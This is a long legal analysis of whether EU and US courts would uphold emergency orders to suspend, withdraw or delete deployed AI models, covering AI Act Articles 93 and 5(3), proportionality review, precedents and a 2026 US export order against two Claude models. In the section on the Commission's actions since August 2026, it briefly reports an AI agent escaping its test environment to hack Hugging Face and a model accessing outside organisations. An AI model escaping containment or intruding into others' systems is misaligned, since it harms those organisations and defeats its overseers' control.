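# Would courts uphold emergency orders to halt or withdraw a deployed AI model?

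## What these orders are and how courts test them

An emergency order against an AI model is a public authority's decision requiring a company to stop offering the model, withdraw it from users or destroy it. The model is a program trained on large amounts of data, and its abilities lie in its weights, the numbers set by training. In June 2026 an order from the US Commerce Department led the American company Anthropic to take two of its Claude models offline. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements on stopping in only seven. No court appears to have given final judgment yet on the withdrawal of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models. Predictions of what judges would do therefore have to draw on their rulings about other things, such as medicines, food,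 feed additives and blocked internet platforms.

Much of the vocabulary comes from the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. The Act defines a provider as whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether or not users pay. A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act classes the most capable of these as having "systemic risk", which means roughly that harm to public health, security or fundamental rights could spread through everything other companies have built on the model.

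### Suspension, withdrawal, recall and deletion

What an order can achieve depends a good deal on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on servers the provider controls, and customers send it requests over the internet. Whoever deploys a model this way fully controls the points of access, as the UK AI Security Institute notes, and can cut users off centrally. The provider of an open-weight model has published the weights, so anyone can download them, alter them and run the model on their own machines.

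A suspension bars a provider from offering a model until a set time has passed or the provider has met some condition. Aviation regulators have long used conditional suspensions. When the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes, it set no date for the aircraft's return. Perez describes how the fleet came back only after a November 2020 directive set out what each aircraft needed before flying again. A hosted model can also be suspended conditionally, or restricted in milder ways. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern models while they run, lists four steps a platform can prepare procedures for: slowing the rate of requests, cutting off a single customer, retiring one version of a model, and closing the platform altogether. Four vendors already offer parts of this. Suspending an open-weight model does much less, because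 the provider can stop its own downloads but cannot control the copies other people already have.

Withdrawal and recall come from product safety law. Withdrawing a toy clears it from the shelves, while recalling it also asks parents to bring back the ones they have bought. The AI Act adapts both terms, as defined on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. Withdrawal (point 17) is any measure "aiming to prevent an AI system in the supply chain" from being made available on the market. Recall (point 16) is any measure aimed at returning the system to the provider, or at "taking out of service or disabling the use" of a system that deployers already have. Deployers are people or bodies that use an AI system for anything other than private, non-professional purposes.

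For a hosted model, the two orders have nearly the same effect. Customers hold no copy to send back, and the provider supplies the model afresh each time it answers a request. The Act defines making a model available on the market as supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, so a withdrawal would probably end service to existing customers as well as new ones. A provider might argue that a withdrawal bars only new customers, which would let firms that already depend on the model keep using it.

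A recall also doesn't have to take the product out of use. In December 2023, the US road safety regulator recalled about two million Teslas over their Autosteer feature. As Perez recounts, the recall was a software update that the company sent over the air, and every car stayed on the road. The provider of a hosted model can change its safeguards in much the same way, without asking its customers to do anything.

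Open-weight models cannot be recalled once they are released, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI. The NTIA, a telecommunications agency within the US Commerce Department, explains why. A developer can withdraw a model by having its weights removed from a distribution platform such as Hugging Face, but people who have already downloaded the weights can share them by other means. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7b model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server to shut down.

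An article in Tech Policy Press argues that bans would still be useful, because users have to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all of those companies. It says outlawing a model would therefore drive it underground and make it unattractive to ordinary firms. That seems right about ordinary firms, but it is less reassuring if the concern is skilled attackers, who are the most likely to keep a copy and run it themselves. The Act defines a recall by what a measure aims to do, so an order that misses many copies may still count as one, though it may not do enough good to be justified.

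The Act's wording also contains a mismatch. The definitions of recall and withdrawal in points 16 and 17 concern an "AI system", the finished product that people use, such as a chatbot. The model is a component of that system. Yet under Article 93, the Commission may request providers to "withdraw or recall the model", according to the consolidated text of July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 93* page. The drafters knew how to cover both, because the definition of making available on the market mentions both systems and models. The 2026 amendments left the two definitions unchanged, as the marked-up version of *Article 3* on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows.

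A court would probably apply the definitions to models, since the terms in Article 93 would otherwise have no settled meaning. It would have to adapt the definition of recall, which covers systems made available to deployers, because a consumer who chats with a model at home is not a deployer.

Deletion orders go furthest, requiring the provider to destroy the weights and sometimes the training data. The best-known examples were issued over unlawful data collection, not dangerous abilities. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum to delete the face recognition models it had trained on users' photographs without proper consent. A 2024 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid required deletion and also banned facial recognition in its shops for five years.

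European data protection authorities have a similar power. The EDPB (2024), the board on which those authorities sit, described it in Opinion 28/2024 as the most severe of several measures. An authority that finds an infringement may fine the company, temporarily limit the data processing, or order the company to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If partial erasure is impossible, the authority may order the erasure of the whole dataset, the model or both, provided that is proportionate. In judging proportionality, it may consider whether retraining the model would fix the problem, how serious the infringement was, and what the measure would cost. These powers do not let an authority delete a model because it is dangerous, though the reasoning about milder options would also apply to an order made on that ground.

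Deletion is permanent unless a copy survives. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a study of American copyright law, compares it with putting a model into storage until the law changes or the parties agree on a licence. The paper finds deletion exceptionally harsh because it wastes all the computing that went into training. Deletion is also hard to verify, because weights can be copied quickly and, as Perez points out, both American orders rely on the company's own sworn statement that it has complied. If the weights are already public, an order to the provider destroys only one of many copies.

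### The questions a court asks

A provider that challenges an order of the European Commission asks the EU's General Court to annul it. The judges decide whether the Commission had the power to make this order against this company, and whether it followed a fair procedure, which normally means hearing the provider and giving reasons. They then consider which right the order affects and whether the order is proportionate. The court can annul the order if it fails on any of these points, so a provider may win on the wording of a statute without the court deciding how dangerous the model was.

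The starting point for rights and proportionality is the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union, whose Article 16 recognises the freedom to conduct a business. Most Charter rights are not absolute, and Article 52(1) sets the conditions for limiting them (European Union, 2012).

A limitation on a fundamental right must be "provided for by law". According to Trstenjak (2023), in *Limitations of Fundamental Rights in EU Law*, the legal basis must itself define how far the limitation goes and protect people against arbitrary interference. The limitation must also "respect the essence" of the right, a core that no public interest can override. Courts decide case by case what that core is. When the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, examined a planned agreement to send airline passenger data to Canada, it held that the data concerned only certain aspects of private life, mainly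 air travel, so the agreement did not affect the essence of the right to privacy.

Next, the limitation must "genuinely meet objectives of general interest" that the Union recognises, or protect the rights and freedoms of others. Public security and public health are familiar objectives, but a challenger could argue that an order using them as a pretext does not "genuinely" meet them. Finally, the limitation must be necessary and proportionate. The outcome of most disputes about Charter rights depends on this last condition.

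Proportionality review has three steps. The court first considers whether the measure can advance its aim at all (suitability). It then considers whether a less restrictive measure would achieve the aim as well (necessity). Finally, it considers whether the measure's harm is out of proportion to its benefit (balancing).

Suppose a bar's live music keeps the neighbours awake, and the town council wants quiet at night. Ordering the owner to repaint the front of the bar would be unsuitable, because it would not reduce the noise. Closing the bar would bring quiet, but it would be unnecessary if banning music after eleven worked just as well. If only closure would work, but the music disturbed just one household on one evening a year, closure would pass the first two steps and fail on balancing, because the owner's loss of a livelihood would outweigh the household's disturbed evening.

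The Court of Justice's standard formula covers all three steps. A measure must be appropriate and necessary, the authority must choose the least onerous of several appropriate measures, and the disadvantages must not be disproportionate to the aims. Trstenjak observes that in practice the Court generally examines only suitability and necessity. The Advocates General, who advise the Court before it decides, tend to add balancing as a separate step. Necessity is therefore the more promising ground for a provider, which can point to a milder measure without having to persuade judges that its losses outweigh public safety.

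### How closely judges look

How strictly judges apply the same test depends on how far they defer to the authority. Where a decision rests on a complex technical assessment, EU courts apply manifest error review. They annul the assessment only for an obvious error, a misuse of powers or a clear excess of discretion, and they may not substitute their own view of the science for the authority's. The authority must still show that it considered all the relevant factors.

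A dispute about titanium dioxide, a white pigment, shows that a regulator can lose even under the lenient standard if the scientific assessment it relies on leaves out relevant factors. In 2019 the Commission followed a scientific committee's opinion and classified certain titanium dioxide powders as a suspected cause of cancer by inhalation. Manufacturers and others sued, and in 2022 the General Court annulled the classification. On appeal, the Court of Justice of the European Union found that the General Court had overstepped by deciding a scientific question for itself, namely whether the committee had used the right figure for the density of the particles, which clump together. It still upheld the annulment, because the committee had not considered all the factors relevant to the study it relied on (*The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification*, 2025).

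Review is stricter on points of law and procedure. Judges decide for themselves whether a statute confers a power and whether the provider had a proper hearing. They also tend to look harder when a measure seriously interferes with a fundamental right. Mendes (2016) draws the line somewhat differently, writing that EU courts have closely scrutinised how the Commission carries out technical assessments but have arguably held back from reviewing its judgments about the public interest. An order against an AI model involves both a technical finding about what the model can do and a judgment about how much risk the public should bear. If Mendes is right, the technical finding is more open to challenge.

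### Interim relief and final judgment

Interim relief is a temporary court ruling that suspends an order until a final judgment decides whether the order was lawful. An interim measure, by contrast, comes from a regulator that has not yet finished its investigation. The closest European text to a suspension order for models provides for an interim measure, in Article 5(3) of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026).

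Interim relief against EU decisions is exceptional because the law presumes that they are valid. According to a Wolters Kluwer commentary, the applicant must show an arguable case on the facts and the law, as well as urgency, meaning that waiting for judgment would cause it serious and irreparable harm.

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, went through both stages. In September 2023 the Commission designated it a "gatekeeper" under the Digital Markets Act, which imposes extra duties on large platforms with that status. ByteDance sued for annulment in November and asked the General Court to suspend the decision in the meantime, arguing that compliance would expose secrets about how TikTok profiles its users. The court's president refused in February 2024 because the company had not shown a real risk of disclosure or of irreparable harm (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Règlement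 sur les marchés numériques*, 2024). The refusal did not prejudge the main case, which ByteDance also lost on 17 July 2024, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2024).

Even under the General Court's expedited procedure, the main case took about eight months. The American order of June 2026 kept Anthropic's models offline for 18 days. If emergency orders are usually that short, the ruling on interim relief may be the only one that comes before the order ends.

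A challenger who wins at that stage may still face a new order. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US Department of the Interior halted deepwater drilling for six months, and a federal court blocked the halt as too sweeping. The department withdrew its order and issued another with the same effect. An appeals court later held that this was not contempt because, in Perez's account, the injunction covered only the order it named and did not stop the department from issuing a new one.

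### An invented case

The following case is invented so that each legal test can be applied to the same facts. A company offers a hosted general-purpose AI model in the European Union. Forty million people there use it, and 3,000 firms depend on it. Testers find a bypass, a way around its safeguards, that gets the model to help with cyberattacks in 30% of attempts.

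## European powers to withdraw a model and the dispute over interim measures

In the invented case, the European Commission could take the model off the EU market. Article 88 of the AI Act gives it exclusive power to enforce the rules for providers of general-purpose AI models, which it exercises through its AI Office. National regulators may ask the Commission to intervene, but the Act gives them no power of their own over a model.

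Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to request a model's withdrawal under Article 93 of the Act. It also claims a faster power to order interim measures in an emergency. It wrote that power into an implementing regulation in July 2026, a secondary rule by which the Commission applies a law adopted by the European Parliament and the Council. Critics argue that the Act contains no such power for the Commission to apply.

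### What Article 93 allows

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers of increasing force: the Commission can demand documents under Article 91, test a model under Article 92 and request measures under Article 93. When testing a model, the Commission may ask under the July regulation for access to the weights, source code and servers, and may require the provider to switch off logging that would track the testers' work.

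The Commission may request three kinds of measures "where necessary and appropriate", according to the consolidated text it publishes. Under point (a), it may request that a provider comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover requirements including technical documentation, a copyright policy and appointing an EU representative. Under point (b), it may request measures to reduce a risk, but only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". Under point (c), it may request that the provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

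Point (c), the harshest, has no written conditions of its own. The Commission does not have to find an infringement, evaluate the model first or classify it as posing systemic risk. The text sets no maximum length for a restriction, no criteria for the model's return and no notice period for customers who need to switch. It does not mention deletion, so the Commission would struggle to justify a deletion order under it. Since the Act defines "making available" as supply on the Union market, a provider that withdrew its model there could keep serving customers everywhere else.

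A provider would argue that lawmakers cannot have meant to protect it better against a software fix than against the loss of its whole European business. On this reading, withdrawal is a last resort for when milder measures have failed, and the evaluation that point (b) requires must come first. The Commission would answer that lawmakers made an evaluation a condition in point (b) but not in point (c). A court would probably not add that formal condition to point (c), but the requirement that measures be "necessary and appropriate" may have a similar effect in practice. Without an evaluation, the Commission would find it hard to show that nothing short of withdrawal would work.

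In the invented case, the model helps with cyberattacks, which raises doubts mainly about compliance with Article 55. That article requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate those risks. Point (a) does not mention Article 55, so the Commission could either request better safeguards under point (b) after an evaluation or go straight to point (c) without one. If it skipped the evaluation because time was short, it could defend a brief restriction more easily than an open-ended withdrawal.

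The AI Office can also choose to open a structured dialogue with the provider before requesting anything. If a provider of a model with systemic risk offers to mitigate the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle an investigation by promising to change their conduct. The provider in the invented case might promise to close the bypass within ten days and to limit security-related requests to verified customers until then.

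Under the July regulation, the Commission may reopen closed fining proceedings if the provider breaks its commitments, if the Commission relied on misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

### Why a "request" is compulsory

A provider that ignores a Commission request risks a fine. The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a measure under Article 93. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The Court of Justice has unlimited jurisdiction over these fines, so it can cancel, reduce or increase them.

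A very rich company might still prefer to pay and keep its model running. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which grow for as long as a company disobeys. But *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, points out that neither the Act nor the draft regulation specified when the Commission could impose these payments on model providers or how high they could go. The final regulation did not specify this either.

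A provider may want to challenge a withdrawal request without waiting for a fine. EU courts hear actions against acts with binding legal effects, and the Act states that the Court of Justice can review all the Commission's decisions under it (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 169*). A court would probably treat a withdrawal request as a decision, even if the Commission argued that it was only a preliminary step, because otherwise a provider would have to disobey the request to get a hearing before a judge. The Commission's own July regulation also refers to a "decision requesting access" to a model under Article 92, although the Act says only "request" there, as it does for withdrawal.

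### The emergency power in Article 5(3)

Evaluations take time, and a provider facing a fine has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings. Article 5(3) of the July regulation lets the Commission act sooner, by adopting a decision that orders interim measures before it opens fining proceedings. The Commission must first make a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight. The case must also be urgent, because of a risk of serious damage to health or safety or because of other public-interest grounds that the Act covers. The only measure the text names is "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The regulation has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page.

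The infringement requirement makes this power narrower than Article 93 in one respect. In the invented case, the attackers' 30% success rate shows that the safeguards are weak, but it does not by itself show that the provider broke its duty to assess and mitigate risks, especially if the provider tested the model thoroughly, missed a new kind of bypass and is already working on a fix. The power may not reach older models for a while, because the Commission can hardly find an infringement of duties that do not yet bind the provider. Providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply with the model rules, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a blog by the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

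### The argument that the power is unlawful

CCIA Europe, a trade association of computer, communications and internet companies, raised the main objection in its response to the draft, *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026). It asked the Commission to delete Article 5(3), or at least to require evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk and to give providers a hearing. The Commission kept the provision without either safeguard.

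The argument starts from the well-established premise that an implementing act cannot go beyond the law it implements. Article 291 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) allows a law to confer implementing powers on the Commission where the law needs uniform conditions for its application. Supplementing or amending a law's non-essential parts requires a delegated act under Article 290, and only the legislature may decide the essential parts.

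The Court of Justice explained the limit in *Parliament v Commission* (C-65/13) in 2014. The Parliament had challenged a Commission decision about EURES, a network through which national employment services share job vacancies. The Court held that an implementing act may add detail to a law if it respects the law's essential general aims and is necessary or appropriate for applying it. It may not supplement or amend the law, even in non-essential elements. The Court found that the EURES decision stayed within these limits.

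The Court also upheld the rule challenged in *Fenix International* (C-695/20), decided in 2023. Fenix runs OnlyFans, a site where subscribers pay creators for content, and keeps 20% of each payment. The British tax authority charged it VAT on the whole payment under an implementing regulation that normally treats online platforms as the seller. Fenix argued that this rule had changed the VAT Directive. The Court disagreed because the directive already treated an intermediary that acts in its own name as the supplier, and the regulation only clarified when a platform does so.

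Both challenges failed, which shows that the Court does not readily strike down implementing acts. But in *Fenix* the directive already contained a rule for the regulation to clarify. To defend Article 5(3), the Commission would have to identify a similar rule in the AI Act.

The next premise is that the articles the Commission cited do not provide a legal basis for interim measures. The preamble of the July regulation cites Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the Act. Article 92(6) concerns evaluations. Article 101(6) requires the Commission to adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may end in a fine. An order that takes a model off the market is neither an arrangement for imposing a fine nor a safeguard for the company, and Article 5(3) applies only before those proceedings begin. The July regulation's description of its subject matter covers evaluations and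 fining proceedings but not interim measures.

The competition case *Ford v Commission* (1984) may also limit the Commission's power to order interim measures. While examining Ford's agreement with its German dealers, the Commission ordered the company to resume supplying them with right-hand-drive cars. The Court annulled that interim order because the Commission could not have included it in its final decision on the agreement. Fining proceedings under Article 101 of the AI Act can lead to no sanction other than a fine, so if the same limit applies to them, the Commission could not use them to impose an interim ban on supplying a model.

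The last premise is that no other provision of the Act gives a power to order interim measures against models. CCIA Europe says that the Act and the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation, a general law on checking products, grant such powers only over AI systems. By contrast, the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act both expressly allow the Commission to order interim measures on a prima facie finding of infringement. Article 5(3) uses almost the same words, but in those two laws the Parliament and the Council wrote them.

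The timing of the 2026 amendments also helps the challengers. On 8 July the legislature adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), which gave the AI Office detailed powers over certain AI systems, including inspections, corrective orders and daily penalties. The legislature left the Commission to settle only technical matters by implementing act, namely limitation periods, access to the file and the disclosure of documents. Twelve days later the Commission used an implementing act to give itself a power to halt models. A challenger would argue that the legislature chose not to grant this power, since it had granted other coercive powers expressly. The inference is reasonable but not decisive, because the legislature may have thought that Article 93 already covered models.

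A provider could also make a constitutional argument based on *Parliament v Council* (C-355/10). In that 2012 case, the Court annulled rules on patrolling the EU's sea borders that let border guards stop, search and seize ships. It held that such powers involved political choices and could interfere so seriously with fundamental rights that the legislature had to decide on them itself. Taking a widely used model off the market is less intrusive than seizing a ship with people aboard, but it still interferes with the freedom to conduct a business.

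### The case for the power

Uuk strongly supports Article 5(3), arguing that the Commission must be able to act before an investigation ends because failures in a model can spread quickly to the companies that build on it and to their users. Uuk calls the power indispensable to credible product safety law and consistent with the precautionary principle, the EU rule that authorities may act against a serious risk before fully proving it.

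These are good reasons for the power to exist, but they do not show who may create it. The precautionary principle governs how an authority uses the powers it has, and a serious danger does not give it a power it lacks. A judge who accepted everything Uuk says about the danger might naturally conclude that the Parliament and the Council should amend the Act.

The Commission's best reply relies on Article 93. Under the Act, the Commission can already request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a provider that refuses. If it can request an indefinite withdrawal without finding any infringement, it should also be able to order a temporary halt after a prima facie finding of one. On this view, Article 5(3) adds no power. It specifies how the Commission will use point (c) of Article 93 in an emergency and adds conditions, much as the VAT rule in *Fenix* specified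 when platforms counted as sellers.

The 1980 competition case *Camera Care* supports this reply. The Court held that the Commission could order interim measures although the competition regulation of the time did not mention them. That regulation let the Commission require companies to end infringements, and the Court reasoned that this power would lose its effect if companies could do irreparable harm during an investigation. It allowed interim measures only in urgent cases and required them to be temporary and open to review by a court. The Commission could argue that Article 93 implies an emergency power in the same way.

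The reply has weak points. Article 5(2) of the July regulation already says that the Commission may use its powers under the Act, including Article 93, before it opens proceedings. Article 5(3) therefore seems redundant unless it goes further, in which case the Commission has added a power. Article 5(3) also lets the Commission "order" what Article 93 lets it "request", although the threat of fines makes that difference smaller than it looks. Even a rule that only fills in the details of Article 93 needs a mandate from the legislature, which Articles 92(6) and 101(6) do not clearly provide.

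The Commission has a further reason to rely on Article 93. Article 101 allows fines for infringing the Act and for failing to comply with a measure under Article 93, but it does not mention interim measures under the July regulation. A provider that disobeyed an order based on Article 5(3) alone could argue that the Commission had no power to fine it. It could not make that argument if the order were also an Article 93 measure.

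On its own, Article 5(3) would probably not survive a well-argued challenge. *Parliament v Commission* forbids even non-essential additions, and a new power to shut down a service looks like an addition. The Court could uphold the provision by reading it as a way of using Article 93, and it often prefers a reading that keeps a rule valid. The Commission's safest emergency order would cite Article 93(1)(c) directly, explain why a halt is necessary and appropriate, and also meet the conditions of Article 5(3). That order could survive even if the Court set Article 5(3) aside.

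The dispute would most likely reach the courts through a challenge to an order. The time limit for a direct action against the July regulation expired in October 2026, but Article 277 TFEU lets a company that challenges a decision argue that the regulation behind it is unlawful. If the Court agreed, it would disregard Article 5(3) in that case without annulling it.

### Models already in use, and cases already open

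Even if the power is valid, it may not cover models already in use. Uuk asked the Commission to confirm expressly that interim measures apply to deployed models, but the final text does not. A provider could point out that Article 93 lists restriction, withdrawal and recall separately, while Article 5(3) names only the prevention of supply. This might suggest that the Commission can only delay a launch.

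This argument is weak for a hosted model. The Act uses "placing on the market" for the first supply of a model and "making available" for any supply. Article 5(3) uses the wider term, "making available", which, like a withdrawal, would probably cover service to existing customers. The word "including" also shows that the named measure is only an example.

The German version, which has equal legal force, also uses the wider term (*Bereitstellung*), but its grammar makes preventing supply something like a purpose of the measures, whereas the English makes it one of the measures. EU courts deal with such differences by looking at a rule's aim, and an emergency power that could not be used against a dangerous model already in use would achieve very little.

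The text gives no clear authority to make a provider of an open-weight model retrieve copies that others hold, and CCIA Europe warns that interim measures may be technically unworkable for such models.

Article 5(3) applies "before opening proceedings", so the Commission apparently cannot order new interim measures under it once it has opened a case about the same conduct. Uuk called this limit arbitrary and asked the Commission to remove it, since complex investigations take a long time and a serious risk may appear halfway through, but the Commission kept it.

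The regulation has no rule for a measure already in force when proceedings open. A court would probably let it continue, because otherwise the Commission would end its own emergency order by opening proceedings. The regulation also sets no end date for interim measures. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission must give an interim measure a fixed period, which it may renew. A careful Commission would do the same here, since an interim measure that lasts a year begins to look like a withdrawal without a full investigation. After proceedings open, the Commission can still order new measures under Article 93.

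### Orders against systems and orders about data

The AI Act has separate rules for orders against AI systems. Under Article 79, a national market surveillance authority that has good reason to think an AI system presents a risk must evaluate it. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority gives the operator at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the operator does not do enough, the authority must restrict the system on the national market or have it withdrawn or recalled.

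The Digital Omnibus removed the most prominent AI systems from national authorities' control. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 75 Mutual Assistance, Market Surveillance and Control of General-Purpose AI Systems* shows that the AI Office already had powers over systems whose provider had also developed the underlying model, but the Act did not make those powers exclusive. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 75* page makes them exclusive, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A national authority worried about a chatbot built on its provider's own model can now only ask the AI Office to look into it, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

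In the invented case, national authorities could therefore act against many of the 3,000 firms that have built their own systems on the model, one system at a time. Only the AI Office could act against the provider's chatbot, and its legal basis there is stronger than under Article 5(3) because the legislature itself granted the powers. Those powers include the corrective measures in the Market Surveillance Regulation, which extend to destroying a product or making it inoperable. The AI Office can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day of non-compliance.

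An order against an AI system usually requires a breach of the rules for systems. Most of the demanding rules apply only to "high-risk" uses, such as recruitment or education, and the Omnibus postponed them to December 2027 or later. An ordinary chatbot that helps with a cyberattack may not break any of the rules for systems. An order against the chatbot also would not stop the provider from selling other companies access to the model.

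Data protection authorities have moved faster than anyone else in Europe. On 30 March 2023 the Italian authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy with immediate effect. It objected that OpenAI had not properly informed people about its use of their data, had shown no legal basis for training on it and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in response. The Garante then set out what the company had to change, and the service returned on 28 April. Although the order formally concerned data, it worked as a conditional suspension of the whole product for about four weeks.

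The Garante used the same power against the Chinese company DeepSeek on 30 January 2025, after the company told the regulator that it did not operate in Italy and was not subject to European law. The order shows how much such a measure depends on the company's cooperation. The app disappeared from the Italian app stores, but people in Italy could still reach the service through its website.

Judges have said little about either order. OpenAI complied with the 2023 order and met its conditions before any court reviewed it. The later litigation concerned a €15 million fine that the Garante imposed in 2024. The Court of Rome reportedly annulled the fine in March 2026, but that does not settle whether the 2023 order was proportionate. No court appears to have ruled on the DeepSeek order.

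The Italian approach would also be harder to repeat now. OpenAI has since set up its main European establishment in Ireland, so the Irish authority leads on its data protection cases. Other national authorities can still take urgent measures on their own territory under Article 66 of the General Data Protection Regulation, but for no longer than three months. Any authority would need a data protection problem to justify such an order, and the bypass in the invented case is not one.

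### What the Commission has done since August 2026

So far the Commission has publicly used only the mildest of its formal powers, the request for information. It had said it would rather begin with informal talks, which it calls technical compliance dialogues. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that there were more than thirty recipients. The letters covered copyright, transparency and the safety of the most advanced models.

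*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told journalists on 11 September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary". He had been asked about incidents in which AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into other organisations' computers. During the summer an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing a Euronews report, says that the AI Office found the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient and sent them requests for information.

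Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One difficulty is that restriction, withdrawal and recall all concern a model's supply to others, while these agents caused harm during the companies' own tests. If the tested model is not yet on the market, the Commission has nothing to withdraw. If it is already on sale, the Commission would still have to explain how taking it away from customers makes the company's testing safer.

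By early December, no withdrawal request under Article 93 or interim measure under Article 5(3) had become public. The next step may be a fining case. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. If it does, it will no longer be able to use Article 5(3) for new measures about the same conduct, and any order to withdraw the models will have to rest on Article 93.

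## The American order that took two Claude models offline

The United States has already used an export law to force a deployed model off the market. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model but differ in their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

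On 12 June, at 5:21 pm Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic needed a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report carried in Newstimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, set no end date and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic believed the government acted because Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Within hours, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer.

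Access came back in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, which Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) puts at more than 100 American companies and agencies. The exemption covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. It left the controls on Fable 5 in place, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the terms again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the shutdown, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* reports. Customers could use Fable 5 again the next day.

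### Why an order about foreigners cut off everyone

American citizens in the United States could lawfully have kept using both models, because the order did not formally ban either one. The export rules define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, along with companies not incorporated in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign persons inside the United States, such as a French student in Boston.

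A filter that caught most foreign users would have been risky too, because a company can break the export rules without knowing it. The Commerce Department accused FedEx of 53 violations for helping to ship aircraft parts and equipment to restricted recipients in France and Pakistan. It alleged that FedEx's screening software flagged a recipient only if the name exactly matched one on the government's list. FedEx paid $500,000 to settle. It later sued, arguing that the department could not hold it liable for aiding violations it did not know about. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected that argument in *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022).

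The government could argue that Anthropic itself chose to cut off Americans. This would be a weak defence, since the order took effect immediately and the company could not separate its customers in time. The argument could still affect who can sue. An American firm with only American staff would have to show that the order caused its loss, even though the order did not bar it from using the models.

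### The two provisions Lutnick cited

Lutnick used an is-informed letter, by which the Commerce Department tells one company that it now needs an export licence. The department had sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letters are private, usually concern particular buyers, and take effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. The order against Anthropic was the first to use export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and its breadth was unprecedented.

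Lutnick cited two provisions as the legal basis for the order. One is in the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which Congress passed in 2018. The other is in the Export Administration Regulations, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security uses to apply the act.

The provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. It gives an is-informed letter as an example, so Lutnick's choice of a letter was probably lawful. But the department should first identify the emerging technology through the Act's process, which involves other agencies and public notice. In Members of Congress' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives asked Lutnick whether the department had followed that process and, if not, what entitled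 it to skip those steps.

The department can hardly have consulted the public about two models that were three days old. It might reply that it only had to identify the general field, and that in 2018 it asked for public comments on emerging technologies, including AI. But the 2018 consultation never led to a general control on AI models, which weakens that reply.

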